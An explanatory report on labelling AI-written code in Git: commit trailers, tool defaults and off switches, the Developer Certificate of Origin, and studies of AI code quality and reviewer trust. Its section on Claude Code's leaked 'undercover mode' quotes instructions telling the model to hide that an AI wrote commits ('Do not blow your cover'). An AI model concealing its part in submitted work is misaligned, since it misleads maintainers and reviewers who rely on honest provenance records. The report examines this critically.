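# Disclosing AI-written code: provenance records, the tools that remove them, and whether disclosure should be required

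## How AI-written code enters a codebase and what trace it leaves

AI-written code is source code that a language model wrote, wholly or partly, at a person's request. The tools that write it can label it, usually with a line of text attached to the change. Users can delete that line, and some tools have a setting to omit it. Companies, open-source projects and regulators therefore have to decide whether to leave labelling to developers or to require disclosure, a statement that AI took part. The question becomes pressing when code fails and someone must find out where it came from.

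AI now writes a large share of new code. On the code-hosting site GitHub, coding agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests (proposals to change a project) opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These agents are AI systems that edit files, run tests and save changes themselves. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) counted 110 million of these pull requests. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) explains that this is a minimum, because the count covers only agents GitHub could detect. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its own new code, subject to engineers' approval, but the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

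### From a prompt to released software

Most software teams keep their code in Git, a program that stores successive versions of a set of files. The files and their history make up a repository. In an invented example, Dana Reyes works on a billing program whose invoice totals are sometimes one cent off, and she asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent searches the files, rewrites a function, runs the tests and edits again.

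Up to this point Git has recorded nothing about who did what. If Dana changes three lines of the same file by hand, nothing in the file distinguishes her lines from the agent's. The only account of the work is the session record, a log of her prompts, the model's replies, the commands it issued and the model version. The tool keeps that log outside the repository, on her machine or its vendor's servers, and whoever controls the storage can delete it.

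The trace in the repository begins with a commit, a recorded change to the codebase that Git stores with its date, a message and the names of an author and a committer. The author made the change and the committer put it into the repository. The programmer Manuel Doninger gives an example in *Two persons involved in a git commit, in github* (2016), a post on the blog The long way through Software Craftsmanship. Doninger contributed a change to EGit without having permission to write to its repository, so Git recorded Doninger as the author and the team member who accepted the change as the committer. The two names match in 99% of commits, according to Santacroce's *Git Essentials* (2021). They differ, for instance, after a cherry-pick, in which someone copies an existing commit onto another line of development and becomes the committer of the copy, while the original author stays the same.

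Git does not verify the author or committer name. According to Git's *Documentation / config / user.txt*, both come from the user's settings, and the user can override them. An agent running on Dana's machine with her settings will therefore commit as Dana Reyes unless the tool supplies another name. GitHub shows the author and committer that Git recorded, according to a reply in *Confused by user info, timestamps, and urls in Commit objects*, a thread on its community forum. A cryptographic signature would be stronger evidence because it ties the commit to the holder of a private key, but an agent with access to Dana's unlocked key can sign with it too.

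Git computes each commit's identifier from the commit's entire contents, including the message, the names and the previous commit's identifier. Changing even one word of the message therefore produces a different commit with a different identifier, and every commit built on top of it changes too. Anyone who already has a copy of the history can notice the substitution. But before Dana shares her work, nobody else has a copy, and she can replace her latest commit with a single command, `git commit --amend`. According to the Git manual, adding the `--reset-author` option makes whoever runs the command the author and renews the date.

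Dana now uploads her commits to GitHub and opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change to the project's other developers, with a description and a discussion thread. GitHub records which logged-in account opened the request and which accounts commented on it or approved it, which Git does not. Some agents open pull requests from their own bot accounts, so the account name identifies them. Others use the account of the person who runs them. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* counted 88,943 pull requests from the account of Copilot, GitHub's own agent, in one 30-day period, and cautioned that counting bot accounts misses AI-written code that people submit under their own names.

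Many agents leave some other attribution marker, meaning any visible sign that AI took part, such as a line in the commit message, a bot account or a notice in the pull request. Amplifying (2026), which keeps an index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub around 1 December and found a public sign of an agent on 17.8%. The gap between this and GitHub's 40% doesn't measure concealment, because GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and a sample of very recent public pull requests may differ from a month's total in other ways.

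While the request is open, Dana can edit its description and replace the commits under it. To add or remove a line in a commit message, Dana can amend the commit and then "force-push" it, which overwrites the earlier version on the server. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, a guide for contributors to open-source projects, gives these steps for adding a required line that was left out.

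A reviewer reads the change and may ask for corrections. Then a maintainer, who has authority over the project, merges it into the main line of the code, and GitHub records who merged it and when. The maintainer can also fold several commits into one and edit the combined message, which sometimes removes markers. After the merge, Dana can no longer rewrite the commit on her own. Someone with permission to overwrite the main line still could, but it would then no longer match the copies other developers hold. A notice that Dana wrote only in the pull request stays in GitHub's database and does not travel with the repository, so a company that copies the code elsewhere gets the commits without it. In *Agent or Human?*, a study of 7.8 million commits, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that agents' markers are often on pull requests and not on the individual commits.

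The last step is the release, when an automated system such as GitHub Actions tests the merged code and builds it into the program that customers install. Commit messages do not normally ship with the program. The publisher can use a version number or a build log to find the exact commit, if it kept the log and the repository. A customer who has only the program cannot see the agent's part in it unless the publisher adds an attestation, a separate statement about how it made the software.

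Suppose the totals go wrong again a year later. A developer runs `git blame`, which prints each line of a file beside the most recent commit that changed it, with the commit's author and date. In the open-source project Hippotat, for example, a blame view of the text file *Developer's Certificate of Origin* shows the commit identifier 1ffdd5d3 and the initials IJ on every visible line. Running this command is the usual first step in tracing a fault, but it can hide an AI agent's involvement in two ways. First, it leaves out the commit message, so the developer has to open the commit to learn whether an agent took part. Second, it shows only the latest change to each line. If a colleague has since renamed a variable on the faulty line, `git blame` names the colleague, and the developer has to look one step further back in the line's history to find the agent's commit.

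### One commit message, with markers and without

The marker most likely to survive all this is a trailer, a structured line at the end of a commit message. Git's manual compares trailers to e-mail headers, since each has a label, a colon and a value. Here is an invented commit message for Dana's fix with three trailers.

```
Round invoice totals once, after tax

Rounding each item before adding them up could leave the
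total one cent off. Add the exact amounts, then round.

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.1
Co-Authored-By: ExampleAgent <agent@example.com>
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

The same message without attribution markers:

```
Round invoice totals once, after tax

Rounding each item before adding them up could leave the
total one cent off. Add the exact amounts, then round.

Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
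```

The two commits contain identical code, and Git lists Dana as the author of both. A later reader can learn from the first message which tool was used and which model it ran, and so where to start looking if that model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake. The second message contains nothing false, but it reads exactly as if someone had fixed the bug by hand, and a reader can't tell from it that a line is missing.

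So a commit without markers is poor evidence that a person wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used research dataset had labelled as human work, which found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0% of them. The check would have missed any agent-written pull requests that had no such signs.

The `Signed-off-by` line, which stays in both messages, refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text by which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence. Linux kernel developers introduced the DCO after the SCO Group, a software company, claimed in litigation in the early 2000s that the kernel contained its code without permission. They wanted a documented chain of who had submitted what. The Linux Foundation describes the DCO as a one-way statement by the contributor, neither a contract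 nor a licence, and contributors need not specify which of its alternative grounds they are relying on. The sign-off is not a cryptographic signature. Security Experts Community warns that "signing" a commit under the DCO means typing a line of text.

The DCO dates from 2004, and its text does not mention tools. The first basis it gives for signing off is that the contributor created the work "in whole or in part", and it is debatable whether that covers a person who typed one sentence and accepted the result. Dana can sign off on the agent's fix in good faith, without mentioning the agent, if she believes she has the right to submit it.

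### Degrees of AI involvement

"AI-written" covers very different amounts of AI involvement. Dana might have typed the new function herself and accepted some of her editor's suggestions for finishing lines, which is called code completion and leaves no trace in the repository. Or the agent might have drafted forty lines, of which she rewrote fifteen. Or she might have glanced at the agent's fix, seen the tests pass and committed it unchanged. In each case Git stores the files before and after the change, but not how they were changed. A trailer applies to the whole commit, so the same `Co-Authored-By` line can appear whether AI wrote one line or all of them.

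Editing also continues after the commit. In a study cited by Horikawa and colleagues, 45.1% of the merged pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were changed further, including to fix bugs and to fit the project's conventions. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of AI-generated code in public projects, gives the mixing of human and AI code and the inconsistent marking of AI use as reasons why changes are hard to attribute reliably.

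Headline figures also blur the line between code that AI wrote and code it helped with. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. EconoTimes reports that number next to Google's 75%, but the two measure different things, and Sonar's includes a good deal of code that a person wrote. A clearer figure comes from *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, which reports that the payments company Stripe now merges over 1,300 pull requests a week in which agents wrote all of the code.

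*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the repairs that follow agents' pull requests, cites Li and colleagues' description of software moving from "human-authored, agent-assisted" work to "agent-authored, human-reviewed" work. With this shift, a missing AI marker hides who wrote the code, not just that the author had help. A reader who trusts the author field will then credit the person named there with having thought through code that they may only have read.

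### Who answers for the code, what produced it, and whether anyone was told

Arguments about marking AI-written code often mix up three separate questions. Responsibility is about which person or organisation must answer for the code if it fails or infringes someone's rights. Provenance is about who or what produced the code, when, and by what process. Disclosure is about whether anyone told the people who receive the code that AI was involved.

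Each of these questions can be settled without settling the others. A company that keeps every session record but tells its customers nothing has provenance without disclosure. A contributor who ticks a box marked "AI used" but keeps no log has disclosed, yet cannot later say which model wrote a faulty line. Dana's sign-off in the second message makes her answerable for her right to submit the code, but it doesn't settle the other two questions.

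The Linux kernel project separates responsibility for AI-written code from disclosure and provenance. *AI Coding Assistants*, its guidance for contributors, prohibits AI agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing rules and take full responsibility for it. A separate `Assisted-by` trailer discloses the tool's name and the model version, which supplies a little provenance, though far less than a session record would. Leaving it out would not make the submitter any less responsible. The common objection that a marker is pointless because the human is accountable anyway therefore applies to responsibility, but not to disclosure or provenance.

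In a dispute that Horikawa and colleagues describe, the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as likely AI-generated. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits carried no agent's marker. The contributor replied that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor was known and had made a limited disclosure, but nobody could establish from the repository what had produced the code. Horikawa and colleagues examined the case afterwards and could not settle it either.

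## What coding tools record by default, and the features that remove it

The missing markers did not settle the media-player dispute, because a commit can lack one for several innocent reasons. The contributor's tool may not add markers by default, an employer may have switched them off, or the contributor may have made the commit by hand after an agent wrote the code. To interpret a missing marker, a reader has to know the tool's default settings and who can change them. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex differ on both points, and some of their defaults changed during 2026.

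### What each tool adds

By default, Claude Code adds a "co-authored-by Claude" line to commits and pull requests, as Anthropic documented in October 2025. Users can turn the line off or, as Horikawa and colleagues note, replace it with any text. In a Hacker News discussion of Claude Code among d4rkp4ttern and others, one developer said their company replaces the default line with its own attribution.

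An employer can keep the marker on or off for all its staff, at least in commits that Claude Code makes. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, an organisation's managed settings override everything a developer sets. Next in precedence come the developer's own choices for a single session or project, then the settings a project shares through its repository, and last the developer's general preferences. An open-source project has much less control, because it can put its preference in the shared file but any contributor can override that file on their own machine.

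Different versions of GitHub Copilot mark commits differently. The cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, is the author of its own commits, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Each commit also has a trailer that links to the session logs. Copilot CLI, the command-line version, has a setting, on by default, that instructs the agent to add a co-author trailer, according to help text quoted by a commenter in the Hacker News thread.

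That trailer appears only if the model follows the instruction to add it. The commenter who quoted the help text had told a model never to credit itself, found that this did not work well, and now runs a script that deletes any credit the model adds.

By default, Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, adds a "Made with Cursor" trailer to commits and pull requests. Users can turn this off for themselves, and an enterprise administrator can turn it off for the whole team, overriding individual settings. Cursor's cloud agents instead commit as "Cursor Agent" and list the user as co-author. In *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a staff member wrote that users could not yet turn this off, called it "a known gap" and suggested ways to remove the name afterwards.

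Even where Cursor has a switch, it has not always worked. In July 2026 a user reported in *attributePRsToAgent*, another forum thread, that the notice still appeared in pull requests after they had turned it off. Cursor's staff replied that the notice seemed to be bypassing the setting.

OpenAI's Codex has the least settled default. In February, OpenAI began instructing the model to add a commit trailer that credits Codex as co-author. Vaughan (2026) described the trailer in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* and said users could blank it out. By May, OpenAI's *Config basics* listed commit attribution as experimental and off by default, and its *Sample Configuration* explained that the trailer works only after the user enables that feature. A later Chinese edition of the sample, *示例配置*, lists neither the trailer setting nor the feature setting. The sample covers most but not all settings, so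 OpenAI may have dropped the feature or merely stopped listing it.

A researcher comparing agents' traces asked on OpenAI's forum why the Codex commits in their data seemed to have no marker at all (*Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*). Horikawa and colleagues left Codex out of their study because their rules, which look for bot accounts and co-author lines, do not identify its commits.

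| Tool | Marker | Default | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude as co-author in commits and pull requests | On | User, or the organisation for everyone |
| Claude Code, cloud and Remote Control sessions | Link to the session, in addition | On | User, project or organisation |
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot as author, person as co-author, link to logs | On | Not stated in GitHub's announcement |
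| Copilot CLI | Copilot as co-author | On | User |
| VS Code with Copilot | Copilot as co-author | Off, after a short period on | User |
| Cursor on the user's machine | "Made with Cursor" trailer | On | User, or an enterprise administrator for everyone |
| Cursor cloud agents | Cursor Agent as author, person as co-author | On | Nobody, according to Cursor's staff in 2026 |
| Codex | Codex as co-author | Off in May 2026 | User |

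The markers also differ in how much they help someone trace a fault. Claude Code's line can include the model and version, such as Claude Opus 4.6. The Cursor and Codex trailers name only the product, which may run many models over a year.

### Three changes of default in VS Code

In March 2026 GitHub (2026) announced co-author attribution for AI-generated code in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. It was the last item in a list of small improvements. The feature was initially off by default, according to It's FOSS, a news site about Linux and open-source software. Courtney Webster, a product manager at Microsoft, then proposed changing the default from "off" to "all", the broadest option. Dmitriy Vasyura of the VS Code team merged the change on 16 April, without a release note or any other notice to users.

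heise online's *WTF*, a report by a German technology site, found a different default, "chatAndAgent", when its staff tried version 1.118. After many complaints Microsoft turned the feature off again, as Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reported. These appear to be the changes that Horikawa and colleagues have in mind when they write that the default changed in three consecutive releases. Vasyura told users that there had been no ill intent, that some customers expect the feature and that many similar tools have it.

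Part of the anger was about consent, because an update could add such trailers without the developer noticing, even if they had decided never to have them. Cursor's users had made the same complaint in *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, where one wanted the company to drop the idea and another wanted a yes-or-no pop-up.

The more damaging complaint came from several users who told Microsoft that VS Code had credited Copilot for commits in which they had not used it, according to heise online. If they were right, the commits from those weeks are a poor sample for judging how Copilot's code performed. A false marker can also mislead an investigator more than a missing one, because a missing marker leaves open whether Copilot was used.

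### Claude Code's session links

A co-author line gives the tool's name. A session link connects the commit to the log of how the agent produced it. GitHub says the link in Copilot's commits helps reviewers see why the agent made a change and helps auditors trace it later.

Claude Code adds a similar link, which met with a very different reception. According to Cornelißen (2026), *Claude Code schreibt Session-Links in Commits*, Claude Code adds a `Claude-Session` trailer with the session's claude.ai address when it commits from a cloud session or under Remote Control, a feature for steering the agent from a phone or browser. In a pull request, the link goes into the description. Claude Code adds the link by default, without asking the user. Anthropic later added a setting that omits it, separate from the co-author line, so users can still disclose that Claude took part.

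Users had known about the link since June, but it only reached the front page of Hacker News at the end of August. An Anthropic employee had replied on 17 August that the link appears only in web and Remote Control sessions and that users can turn it off. Eleven days later a user objected that in current versions practically every session was remote, and a second user agreed. Cornelißen could confirm only half of this, because Anthropic documents that the link is on by default but not whether Remote Control starts by default for users whose organisation has set no rule. A team therefore can't tell from the documentation whether its commits contain links.

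When Cornelißen's own team checked, it found the trailer on 16 commits in one private repository and four in another. Nobody on the team had turned the trailer on or noticed it before then.

The stronger part of the privacy objection is that the session link is hard to remove once a commit is public. The link is then in every copy of the repository, turning off the setting afterwards leaves it there, and removing it would mean rewriting the shared history. It is less clear what a stranger could learn from the link. One developer had to open a second account to test whether an outsider could read the linked session, and Cornelißen complains that the tool does not make the access rules clear to the person whose session it is. That is a good reason for the tool to ask before adding the link, but it isn't evidence that anyone's prompts leaked. In a GitHub comment, one user also alleged a breach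 of European data protection law. Cornelißen gives the allegation no weight by itself, because it is one user's opinion and not a regulator's assessment.

According to Anthropic's settings documentation, turning off the links in a personal settings file has no effect in a cloud session, which runs on another machine. For those sessions, the links have to be turned off in the project's shared file or in settings that the organisation sends from Anthropic's server. A developer who relies on the personal file may not realise that cloud sessions still add the links.

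### Undercover mode

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines. Within hours developers had copied the code to GitHub and were analyzing it. One file contained a feature that Anthropic's programmers had named "undercover mode".

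Undercover mode was available only to Anthropic's employees, for whom the company builds a separate version of Claude Code. The build process for the customer version deletes the staff-only code and leaves the mode's remaining functions doing nothing, so no outside user could have switched it on.

In the employees' version, undercover mode came on automatically. The program compared the repository's address with a list of Anthropic's internal repositories and stayed undercover unless it found a match. An unfinished check counted as no match, and so did a folder that was not a repository. Employees could force the mode on inside an internal repository, but nobody could force it off. The programmers explained in a comment that the mode guards against leaks of model codenames, so when the program cannot tell whether a repository is internal, it should assume that it is not. They also wrote a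 one-time notice to tell employees about the automatic setting.

While the mode was on, Claude Code instructed the model to keep codenames, the version numbers of unreleased models, and the names of internal projects, tools and chat channels out of commit messages and pull requests. The model was also to leave out the words "Claude Code", any mention that it was an AI, any hint of which model it was, and co-author lines or other attribution. The instructions included the phrases "Do not blow your cover" and "Write commit messages as a human developer would". The program also withheld the model's own name from it, presumably to prevent the model from leaking it.

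Commenters in the Hacker News thread disagreed about the purpose of the instructions. The commenter hombre_fatal thought they were clearly about internal information, since ordinary users have no codenames to leak and can already turn off the co-author line. The commenter mzajc replied to people who took this view by quoting the rules against mentioning AI at all. In mzajc's view, the mode had the model pretend to be human, as its name suggested, and it was worse that Anthropic had written it for public repositories.

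The comment at the top of the file supports the first reading, since it gives preventing leaks as the reason for stripping attribution. The mode also comes on when in doubt and can't be forced off, as a programmer worried about codenames would want. Nothing in the file mentions avoiding reviewers' prejudice against AI or getting around a project's rules. One commenter guessed that Anthropic was using open-source reviewers to secretly test its models, but nothing in the code supports that.

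But the instructions went further than their purpose required. Their examples of forbidden text included a co-author line for Claude Opus 4.6, a version they did not list as unreleased. A line that credited only "Claude" would have revealed no codename, and the program could already produce that name. In *source dump of claude code*, a copy of the leaked files, the attribution code falls back on the generic name "claude" for models it does not recognise. Perhaps the programmers thought a total ban safer than trusting a model to judge which names were secret. A maintainer who read a commit made under these instructions would have taken it for an employee's own work.

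Anthropic instructed its model to conceal its part in work that an employee submitted. Describing this as "AI passing as a human developer" is slightly inaccurate, because the instructions governed what the model wrote in messages, and the file gives no sign that the agent had an invented identity or worked without an employee. In a project that requires disclosure, the employee would have had to add the notice by hand.

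The leaked files do not show how many public commits undercover mode affected, and it is not known whether the mode is still in use. Anthropic told Axios that the leak was a packaging mistake caused by human error and that it exposed no customer data. The company did not mention undercover mode in that statement and does not appear to have explained it publicly since.

### How a marker goes missing

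"Removing attribution" can refer to four things, and they differ in who made the choice and in what an investigator could still find.

Some AI-written code never carries a marker. VS Code and Codex don't add one when their attribution is off by default, and neither does any agent whose user makes the commits personally. One commenter in the Hacker News thread described letting Claude write a first pass, editing it by hand, asking for another change, editing again and then committing the result without Claude's help. The commenter concealed nothing, and readers can't infer a developer's intentions from a missing marker.

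Developers don't always choose these settings themselves. An enterprise administrator can turn off Cursor's trailer for the whole company, and individual developers may not know. Readers of the repository can't see who made the choice, but the company can find out and be asked to justify it.

An ordinary setting leaves out only the trailer, so the model may still mention elsewhere in the message that an AI wrote the code. Undercover mode instructed the model to keep any such mention out of the whole message. Anthropic was probably not alone in this, since users can write similar standing instructions for their own agents, but its instruction is the one whose wording is public.

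Finally, someone can remove a marker after the tool has added it. Dana can amend her commit before she shares it, a maintainer can accidentally drop the line when combining commits, and some Linux kernel maintainers deliberately strip tags. The original may survive in another developer's copy, the pull request or the vendor's session log. A rule for toolmakers could change the defaults and forbid instructions to conceal AI use, but it would not apply to a developer who edits a message by hand.

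### Reasons for an off switch

Confidentiality is a good reason to leave out particular details. Anthropic had a legitimate interest in keeping codenames private, and a contractor may not want a link to its own session in a client's repository. Cornelißen adds that such a link can raise issues under contract clauses about AI use, which the contractor should have settled first. But if a contract restricts AI, the client has the most reason to know, and hiding the marker does not cure the breach.

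Many developers see the markers as free advertising. One compared them to "Sent from my iPhone" at the foot of an e-mail, and another thought a real disclosure would warn of AI-generated code without naming a product. They have a point about the vendors' motives, and "Made with Cursor" does read like a slogan, but the product's name is useful to readers. One commenter who wanted to keep the markers expected it to matter more and more which model had written a piece of code, and another reviews AI code differently because it contains different kinds of mistakes. The advertising complaint is a reason to use a plainer marker, such as the Linux kernel project's `Assisted-by`. In *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*, Cursor's staff acknowledged that their trailer did not match the kernel's format and advised kernel developers to turn it off or rewrite it, so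 in this case the off switch helps people follow a disclosure rule.

Others object to crediting AI tools because people are responsible for the code. A developer in the Hacker News thread wrote that a project's history should track accountability, and asked whether a code checker that works like a spellchecker should be credited as a co-author too. This is a fair objection to the word "co-author", since the person who submits the code is accountable for it. But a person can be accountable for code that a tool wrote, so the objection doesn't rule out recording the tool. The comparison with a code checker also fails when an agent wrote the whole change. As another commenter pointed out, an editor needs constant human input to produce anything.

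Developers also worry about how a marker will make them look. One told Microsoft that the surprise Copilot credit could make it seem that they had used an AI tool their company had not approved. That is a serious complaint if they hadn't used it, because the record would be false, but if they had, their employer was entitled to know. Some contributors want to avoid maintainers who reject AI code on sight. Their fear is reasonable, because one commenter openly uses Claude's name on a contributor list to decide whether a project deserves any attention. An off switch protects those contributors from prejudice, but it also takes the decision about whether to accept AI code away from the maintainers who have to review and look after it.

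Legal caution is the weakest reason for not recording AI use. One commenter advised people who were unsure of the legal risk not to document it. Another replied that ignorance would not excuse copying someone's code, and that without a record nobody would know which parts to replace. Horikawa and colleagues, who tried to detect agents' work after the fact, also favor keeping a record. They urge toolmakers to record attribution when code is committed, because later detection cannot recover a marker that someone has removed.

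## Deciding what disclosure is for

Horikawa and colleagues want tools to record attribution at the moment of the commit, but that leaves open how much to record. The label "AI" is easy to add and reveals nothing confidential, while a full session record may contain a client's secrets, and someone has to store it for years. An organisation needs to decide what the record is for before it can choose between them. Most of the reasons people give for disclosure fall under five purposes.

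| Purpose | What to record | Who needs it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing reviewers' effort | Extent of the AI's part, and what a person has checked | Reviewers and maintainers | Until the merge |
| Managing licence and copyright risk | Which lines, which tool and model version, sometimes the prompt | The code's owner, its lawyers, anyone who redistributes it | As long as anyone distributes the code, plus time for late claims |
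| Tracing failures | Model version, prompt, ideally the whole session record | Maintainers and investigators | As long as anyone runs the software |
| Measuring AI use | Yes or no and the tool's name, in one format everywhere | Managers, researchers, regulators | As long as they compare figures over time |
| Giving credit honestly | Who did what, in plain words | Readers, fellow contributors, employers | As long as the human credits stand |

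### Why the records differ

An agent can produce a change much faster than a person can check it, so reviewers want help deciding where to spend their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, found that they did not reject AI-written pull requests outright. Their willingness to put effort into reviewing one depended on a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, testing beyond the automated checks, and an identifiable person who would maintain the code after merging. A yes-or-no disclosure of AI use provides none of this information. Naming the model version rarely helps either, unless the team already knows that a particular model makes a particular mistake.

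Managing licence risk requires a more precise record of which code a model wrote. If someone claims that a model reproduced their program, the company must find that code and replace it. A marker on the whole commit doesn't distinguish one autocompleted line from a module that an agent wrote from scratch. The prompt matters here mainly when the developer asked the agent to imitate an existing product.

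Someone investigating a failure starts from a faulty line of code and works backwards. The model version lets them look for other code by the same model, and the prompt lets them check whether the agent misunderstood the developer's request or the developer asked for the wrong thing. Prompts often contain confidential material, so this record should be available to investigators but not to everyone.

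Measurement needs much less detail about each change but far more consistency. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' traces. Their data up to autumn 2025 contained 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. They found only 843 commits by Codex, although another dataset had counted 814,522 Codex pull requests. They attribute this to projects that combine a pull request's commits into one at the merge, which erases the marker. Research on quality also depends on markers. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* covers AI-written commits in over 6,000 repositories, and its researchers identified all of those commits from explicit Git metadata.

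Honest credit depends mostly on wording. "An agent wrote this and Dana reviewed it" is accurate, while "co-author" may overstate or understate the agent's role. Readers don't need the prompt or the product's name.

Dana's `Assisted-by` trailer is enough for counting and for starting an investigation, but it is too coarse for a reviewer or a lawyer. Putting the prompt in the commit message would help the investigator, but it would also publish the prompt to everyone who copies the repository.

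Some of the purposes also conflict. Someone measuring AI use wants a marker on every commit made with any AI help. Once most commits carry one, reviewers can no longer use it to find the changes that need extra attention. An organisation with several purposes therefore needs more than one record, such as a short trailer in the commit, a note in the pull request on how much AI was used and how the code was checked, and a session record with restricted access.

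### What a reviewer can learn from a marker

A marker can direct a reviewer's effort only if AI-written code needs different checking. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, tested whether it differs from human code in real projects. They searched GitHub for code comments such as "by ChatGPT", covering 11 AI tools through the end of 2025. After removing false matches with fixed rules, a language model and manual checks, they had 19,816 files. Many comments referred to a single function, so the researchers extracted only the code each comment covered.

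They then looked for up to two pieces of human code to compare with each AI-written piece, from the same repository, in the same language, of similar length and from as near a folder as possible. To reduce the chance of including unmarked AI code, they took the human code from before the project's first known AI commit. The final comparison covered 36,855 AI-written functions and similar units, and 7,471 whole files.

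Across 77 measures, many differences between AI-written and human code were statistically significant, but nearly all were small. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of error, raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The lower rate is not clear evidence that AI-written code is better, because the largest group of alerts for both concerned unused code, which is more often untidy than dangerous. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI-written code and 0.52 for human code.

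The AI-written code differed little from the human-written code in the first week after a commit, but people had edited it more often within 30 and 90 days, and it took longer to settle. A minority of commits accounted for the extra work. Besides warning the first reviewer, a marker could help a team schedule a second look a month or two after the merge.

Mao and colleagues' method limits how far these results generalize. They could identify AI-written code only where a developer had disclosed it in a comment, and those developers may be more careful than others. Most of the comments named general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the study is less informative about agents that write whole pull requests. The human code was also older than the AI code. In a manual check of 100 sampled functions, 13 were not the code that the comment described as AI-generated. Such errors would make the two groups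 look more alike than they are.

Results for individual languages are even harder to use because studies disagree. Mao and colleagues found high-risk alerts to be more frequent in AI-written C and less frequent in AI-written Java and Python. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which compares human code with functions generated by several models, reports the reverse in all three languages. Its AI functions were also about half as long as the human ones. Mao and colleagues did not see this gap in real projects, and they suggest that developers revise a model's output until it fits the surrounding code.

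The tool matters too. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, against 1.6% of human ones. For OpenHands, an open-source agent, they undid 1.38% of the agent's commits and 1.03% of human ones. These rates also reflect what people use each tool for, but they are another reason to doubt that "AI" alone is much of a warning about quality.

Reviewers may still want to know about AI use because they are judging whether anyone understands the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which also draws on responses from 239 practitioners, reports that 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause on an AI-written change for 29.3%, about twice the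 share for a human-written one.

Those are accounts of what people think they do, and the experiments that Rahman and colleagues summarise are less clear. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, and varied whether it appeared to come from a human or an AI. The apparent source had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, students inspected and repaired code differently, and in some respects better, when they knew a model had written it. That study had only 28 participants, and they were repairing code, not approving it. On this evidence, a marker may prompt more careful work, but a team that wants better reviews would probably gain more by keeping changes simple.

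### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

If a marker brings extra scrutiny or a lower opinion of the author, some people will leave it out. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) looked for such effects in 14,300 commits made between 2023 and 2025 in 7,393 GitHub repositories. In 29.5% of them, the message explicitly credited AI with writing the code or helping, and in another 64.8% it only mentioned an AI tool. Explicit credit was far more common in commits mentioning Claude (80.5%) than in those mentioning Copilot (9.0%). Kraishan interprets this as developers being strategically vague, to seem open without inviting scrutiny.

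Kraishan's 29.5% is not the share of AI users who disclose, and the data cannot be used to calculate that share. Kraishan found the commits by searching for AI keywords such as "copilot", so a developer who used AI without mentioning it had almost no chance of entering the sample. The search also caught commits about AI products. "Adding Copilot support" counts as a mention without credit, although a person may have written every line of that change.

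Kraishan also appears not to have applied the stated selection rules. The study was supposed to cover repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), but 92.8% of the commits came from repositories with fewer.

The gap between Claude and Copilot probably comes less from strategy than from Claude Code's default co-author line, which Copilot's editor suggestions lacked for most of the period. Kraishan instead credits the communities around the tools and Anthropic's emphasis on transparency. Whatever the causes, comparing tools in this sample cannot distinguish developers who decided to disclose from those who left a setting alone.

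Kraishan also compared how people responded to 311 pull requests with explicit credit and 2,897 that only mentioned a tool. The first group drew 21% more comments on average (3.68 against 3.05). The reported 23% increase in questions refers to the share of comments that contained one (38.4% against 31.2%). The number of formal reviews did not differ significantly, and the tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups. The effects are small, and since the comparison group includes work that no AI wrote, they don't measure what a developer would gain by hiding AI use. Maintainers who ask for disclosure would also hope to see a few more questions.

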